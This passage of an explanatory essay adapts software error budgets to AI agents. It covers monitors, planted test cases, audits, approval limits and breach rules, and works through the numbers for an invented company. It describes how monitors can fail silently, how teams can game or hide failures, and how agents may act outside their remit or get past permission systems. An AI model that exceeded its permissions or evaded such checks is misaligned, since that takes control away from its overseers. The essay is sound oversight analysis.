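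The NRC and HSE set the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI companies usually set their own limits as well as showing that they meet them.

This matters because the company doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion but could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer can lose at most its $50 billion of assets. It gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 20%. If it had to pay for all the harm, that threshold would be 1%. Users also benefit from the model, so the right limit for society may be somewhat above 1%, but people who never use the model would share the harm. A developer that cares about more than profit would be more careful, though this may put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

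A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, should decide how much risk an AI company may impose on other people. Developers argue, with some reason, that they understand their models best and that regulation moves slowly. Their understanding helps them estimate the risk, but it doesn't help them decide how much of it other people should bear. Leaving the decision to a legislature or regulator is still an incomplete solution, because a model can harm people in other countries who have no vote on its limit.

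Companies can still separate the roles internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that different people should be responsible for owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the controls work. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, but the company still writes the standard.

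The US government has so far preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and the vice president praised this approach when the White House announced its "super intelligence" accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Six companies signed the voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

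The companies have now committed to minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, and to hiring an external auditor to verify the safety of their models. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) cites the White House as its source for both commitments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from accreditation rules, but the question is fair, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

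Standards for internal controls can require a company to test its monitors, record incidents and report them to its board. A company could do all of this well and still accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe every year. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its procedures, but would have no agreed basis for objecting to that risk unless the standards also set a limit on it.

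## How do you write a failure budget down?

Companies that run large websites have for years used one short document to set a limit on failure and the consequences of exceeding it. The best-known template comes from Google's books on site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. Several recent proposals for AI agents borrow from it.

### Error budgets in software

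The team responsible for a service first sets a target, such as working 99.9% of the time. The error budget is the rest:

**error budget = 1 − target**

A failure budget of 0.1% allows about 43 minutes of downtime over 30 days. Big services often count failed requests instead, so a service that receives one million requests in four weeks is allowed to fail 1,000 of them.

*Embracing Risk* describes how Google uses this figure. Product managers set the target, a monitoring system measures the result, and developers can release new features while any of the budget is left. Once outages have used it up, releases stop and engineers work on reliability. The budget settles a long-running dispute between developers, who are rewarded for new features, and operations engineers, who are rewarded for stability. Developers who are close to the limit ask for more testing themselves, because another outage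 would delay their own launch.

The agreed consequence of exceeding a failure budget matters more than the number chosen for it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the consequences for a sample game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts every change except urgent fixes and security patches. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to investigate it and fix the cause. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that without a formal commitment like this, the target is just another number to report. The EU's 2% threshold for spending errors is much like that, because payments continue even though the EU exceeds it every year.

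Engineers also need to know how quickly a service is using its budget. They calculate a burn rate:

**burn rate = current error rate ÷ error rate that would use up the budget exactly on time**

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* works this out for a 99.9% target over 30 days. If 0.1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 1 and the budget lasts the whole month. If 1% fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget is gone in three days. A complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the month's budget in 43 minutes.

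Google suggests calling an engineer at once if a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If it uses 10% in three days, someone can look at it the next working day. A single alarm isn't enough, because one set at a burn rate of 36 would never go off at 35, even though that rate would use up the month's budget in under 21 hours.

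The method needs changes before it suits AI agents. A failed web request is usually visible at once, but a failure budget limits failures that nobody noticed, so the company has to estimate how fast it is using up the budget. Freezing releases also helps less with agents. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a service tends to recover when releases stop, but an agent that isn't changed keeps making the same mistakes.

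Very strict targets are hard to meet, even for websites. With a target of 99.999%, a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before most alarms would reach anyone. Google concludes that engineers can meet such a target only by designing the system so that a complete outage is very unlikely.

### Recent proposals for AI agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, carry the error budget over to agents almost unchanged. They count decisions instead of requests:

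**budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions**

Under Telukunta and colleagues' rule, policy breaches, actions outside an agent's remit and cost overruns all draw on the same budget. Agents can do more without approval while plenty of the budget is left, and less as it runs down. This automatic link is useful after a bad week because nobody has to argue for a restriction. But a broken monitor records no failures, so the budget stays untouched and agents gain freedom just when nobody can see what they do with it. It would be safer to restrict agents automatically but have a person approve every expansion of their freedom. Telukunta and colleagues studied incidents, tools and deployments, but didn't test whether their rule reduces harm.

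Teams can also game a single pool. With a target of 99.99%, the invented company's million daily actions would give it a budget of 100 failures a day. If a team split every action into two, the budget would double without any change in the work. A cost overrun would also use as much of the budget as a deleted database.

*Evaluation Blindness* avoids part of this problem by setting a separate budget for each of four risk classes. For every 1,000 requests, it allows 1 failure in decisions such as credit or medical triage, 5 in customer service, 20 in internal tools and 100 in experiments. It also weights failures by severity, so a critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

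These limits are looser than they look. In the paper's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. The paper reports that this uses 50% of the budget, but its own formula gives 5%. The assistant could have 33 critical failures a month and stay within its limit. The formula also counts only observed failures, although the paper classes 19 of 36 documented public incidents as silent, meaning no alarm went off.

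Other researchers set limits for each action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer networks, caps the probability that a change breaks the rules. It also recommends explicit rules for when to stop, such as when evidence is missing or a check fails. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the system charges each action with side effects against a reserve. If the charge exceeds what is left, the system switches to a milder action or asks a person. Both methods can stop a harmful action before it happens, which a monthly total can't do. But someone has to estimate the risk of each action, and few companies have enough data to check estimates as low as 1 in 10,000.

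In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) treats an agent's freedom as a privilege limited by money, risk and reviewers' attention. Each class of risk has its own required tests and reviews. Bhati presents these ideas as hypotheses, and warns that using a related measure of finished work to score individual developers would encourage gaming.

Government guidance has been more useful for sorting failures than for setting limits. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes how the software company Dayos sorted failures for an agent that handles IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

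| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Correcting links between systems | Propose a fix that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

IMDA's account doesn't include how many errors Dayos would accept in a fortnightly audit, or what would happen if auditors found more. NIST, the US standards institute, has an initiative on AI agents that aims for industry-led standards, public trust and interoperability.

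### Drawing up the budget

None of these proposals is a complete failure budget, but together with the earlier calculations they suggest a procedure:

1. List the possible failures. Go through every tool and permission the agents have and consider the worst use of each. A list of past incidents would include only failures that somebody noticed.
2. Sort them into failure classes by severity and reversibility. The manager of a business process knows best what an error would cost, but may also want to play it down. *Recursive Governance* (2026) therefore requires the business owner to score the potential harm and the chief risk officer to countersign.
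3. Choose a unit for each class. A count of undetected failures is safer than a rate, which lets harm grow with traffic. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other measures, such as how often a supervisor has to step in. That figure helps with planning staff, but supervisors step in only when they notice something.
4. Choose a period. It should be short enough for the company to survive a whole period in which the monitor doesn't work.
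5. Set a limit and a confidence level, which is how sure the company must be that the true number is below the limit.
6. Name the evidence, and test the checks that produce it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in which 67 checks had run on empty text for months without anyone noticing. Its developers now plant violations to find out whether the checks work.
7. Assign the audits. Write down who does them, how many they do and whom they report to.
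8. Name an owner who doesn't gain from deployment. Google lets a team that is struggling to launch features loosen its own target. That may be acceptable when the harm is a few more failed requests, but not when an agent can hurt people who never chose to use it.
9. Decide what happens on a breach before one occurs.
10. Set the date and the events that end the budget.

### A budget for the invented company

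The budget below uses the same daily failures as the earlier comparison of audit methods: 90 minor ones at $1,000 each, and ten serious ones at $41,000 each among the 10,000 sensitive actions. Some actions could also do catastrophic harm, but they are too rare to appear in these averages.

| | Cheap and reversible | Costly but recoverable | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Breaking a test version of a program | Deleting rows from a live database | Destroying the backups |
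| Expected undetected failures | 36 a day | 15 a month | Too rare to measure |
| Limit | 50 a day, averaged over a week | 30 a month | No allowance; at most 10 approval requests a year |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | Sampling can't provide it |
| Evidence | 700 planted cases a week | 600 planted cases a month, and second audits of 1 in 20 cleared actions | Daily attempts to get past the permission system |
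| Money set aside | Running costs | $615,000 a month, plus a reserve of $2.7 million | No reserve would be enough |
| Owner | Chief risk officer | Chief risk officer | Board's risk committee |

**Cheap and reversible failures.** At the monitor's higher threshold, people review about 1,040 flags a day on ordinary actions, catch 60% of the 90 failures, and miss the other 36. The lower threshold would catch 18 more but add about 8,900 reviews, at a cost of roughly $2,500 per extra failure caught. The company keeps the higher threshold because each failure costs only $1,000.

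The limit has to be above 36 because the company can only estimate the true number. In a typical week, people catch 378 real failures and 420 of the 700 planted ones. The estimate is

**378 × 280 ÷ 420 = 252 a week, or 36 a day**

with a 95% interval from 30 to 43. The company has kept its budget if the top of the interval is below 50. By chance alone, it would fail this test in about three weeks a year. A limit of 45 would cause false breaches far more often.

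Teams may be tempted to use all of a limit of 50 failures a day. Google wants this to some extent for websites, and treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because extra reliability means fewer new features. But if the invented company rose from 36 failures a day to 50, it would cause about $5 million of extra harm a year. The document should therefore state the expected number next to the limit, and the owner should ask for an explanation if the estimate stays above 36 for a month. Teams also can't save unused allowance for later.

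The company tolerates some failures whether or not it writes down a limit. But a written limit of 50 failures a day will look to some people like permission to cause them, and a victim's lawyer might well read it out in court. The document should say that the limit covers only failures nobody caught, and that staff must repair every failure they find and compensate anyone it hurt.

**Costly but recoverable failures.** The company can afford a much stricter monitor for sensitive actions. In the earlier cost table, raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 10%. With 10,000 actions a day, that adds 700 reviews a day and catches one more failure every two days, at a cost of $7,000 per extra failure caught. That is well worth it when each failure costs $41,000. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost about $90,000 for each further failure caught, so the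 company stops at 95%.

It then misses half a failure a day, or 15 a month, and sets aside 15 × $41,000 = $615,000 a month for them. In a typical month people catch 285 real failures and 570 of the 600 planted ones, so the estimate is

**285 × 30 ÷ 570 = 15 a month**

with an interval from 10 to 22. With a limit of 30, false breaches should happen only every few years.

A month is too long to wait if the monitor fails completely. Ten serious failures would get through each day, a burn rate of 10, and the month's allowance would be gone in three days. So the company also checks each day's 20 planted cases. If the monitor misses five or more, which would happen by chance about once a year, someone investigates at once.

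The reserve covers a flaw that the planted cases don't reveal. Suppose an update changes the agents' serious failures into a kind that neither the monitor nor the testers recognize. All ten failures a day then get through, but auditors who re-examine 1 in 20 cleared actions would find three or four within a week. By then, 9.5 × 7 = 66.5 extra failures would have got through, costing about $2.7 million. If an update could also make serious failures more common, the company needs a larger reserve.

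Under this budget, 36.5 failures a day go undetected, compared with 20 when the company used the lower threshold for everything, so a limit of 20 on the total number of failures would have ruled it out. But it is the better policy, because the daily harm falls from $100,000 to $56,500 and the cost of reviewing flags falls from $50,400 to about $10,300. Planted cases and second audits add roughly $2,600.

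For **catastrophic failures**, the company removes permissions wherever it can. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), for example, agents that manage cloud software can read live systems freely, need approval to change them, and can't delete anything in them. IMDA describes a payroll agent whose credentials limit the total it can pay, with the human resources director setting the limit before each month's run. A limit like this can keep an otherwise ruinous loss small enough for the company to recover.

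Prior approval is weaker protection than removing the permission. Suppose the company tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If 1 in 10,000 requests for approval would be catastrophic, and a careful approver misses one dangerous request in ten, the number of requests it can allow is

**(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10,000 × 1/10) = 10 a year**

With two requests a day, the annual chance would be about 1 in 137. Nobody can verify either of the assumed rates, so the company should treat ten as a rough guide and leave most of this work to people.

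Approval should also cover only the action that the approver saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to one exact command and lets it expire, so an agent can't reuse it for something else. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, allows permanent approval of a type of shell command, but requests approval again if a command is suspicious. Permanent approval is convenient for routine work but too loose for actions that could ruin the company. If no approver is available, the request should be denied.

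### What happens after a breach

The company's first response to a breach should be mild, because some breaches are due to chance. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on releases as a last resort and suggests first agreeing to shift developers' time from new features to reliability. The invented company could use these rules:

- After one week over the limit for minor failures, the owner looks for a cause and doubles the number of planted cases.
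- After two such weeks in a row, which would happen by chance only about once in six years, agents lose the type of task that produces the most failures.
- After a month over the limit for serious failures, agents need approval for every change to a live database until the estimate is back under the limit.
- If one cause produces six serious failures in a month, 20% of the allowance, the team has to fix it before doing other work.
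- If a forbidden action gets past the permission system, every agent with access to that system stops, even if the action did no harm.

For deliberate attacks, the company has to use the miss rate from worst-case tests instead of the one from planted cases. A single confirmed attempt in any class should count as a breach.

If a breach damages people's careers, they will hide failures. Thurgood's policy states that it isn't meant as a punishment, and that a freeze gives the team permission to concentrate on reliability. Hidden failures are a bigger problem for an AI company than for a website, because they also distort the estimate of undetected failures. If a team kept half of its 378 caught failures out of the records, the estimate would fall from 36 undetected failures a day to 18. The count should therefore come directly from the reviewers, and a failure that a team reports should never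 count against it more than one that auditors find.

Teams can also disagree about which failures count against the budget. Under Thurgood's policy, a team must work on reliability if miscategorized errors hid a breach, but is excused if errors used up budget without affecting any users. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. In an AI company, the chief technology officer may want to keep the agents running, so the budget's owner should decide instead. A failure caused by a supplier's faulty model should still count, because the harm is the same.

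### How to stop the limit from rising

After a breach, the easiest way to comply is to raise the limit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. When it damaged them and the shuttles still returned safely, engineers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, and then accepted worse damage on later flights. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's rules throughout. In January 1986, a seal failed during a cold-weather launch of Challenger, and all seven people aboard died.

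Suppose the invented company raises its limit for minor failures by 20% after each breach. After four breaches the limit is 104 a day, more than the 90 minor failures its agents cause in total. The company could then switch off the monitor for ordinary actions and still stay within its budget.

The company should be able to raise a limit, since costs change and the first estimate may have been wrong, but not while it is in breach. Anyone who proposes an increase should have to use the marginal rule to show why catching the additional failures it would allow is no longer worth the cost. The document should also list every earlier limit, so that readers can compare the new one with the original as well as with last year's.

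### When the budget lapses

Thurgood's policy schedules a review about a year after its approval. A year is too long for AI agents, because developers replace their models every few months. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes require a review, including new models, modified tools, a different business setting and signs of worse performance. A small change to an agent's instructions might need only a light review, while a new model or more freedom to act might need a full one.

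The invented company's budget lapses after three months, or earlier if the agents get a new model or new permissions, or if traffic grows by more than 15%. With 15% more traffic, the agents would cause about 41 undetected minor failures a day, and the top of the weekly interval would be just under 50. Beyond that, the company would fail its test in about half or more of all weeks, even though the agents were no worse than before.

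When the budget is due for renewal, testers can run 600 planted cases through the checks in a day or two, and reviewing the flagged ones costs less than $3,000. The tests need new cases as well as the old ones, because a new model may fail in new ways. If nobody renews the budget in time, the agents can still read files but can no longer change anything.
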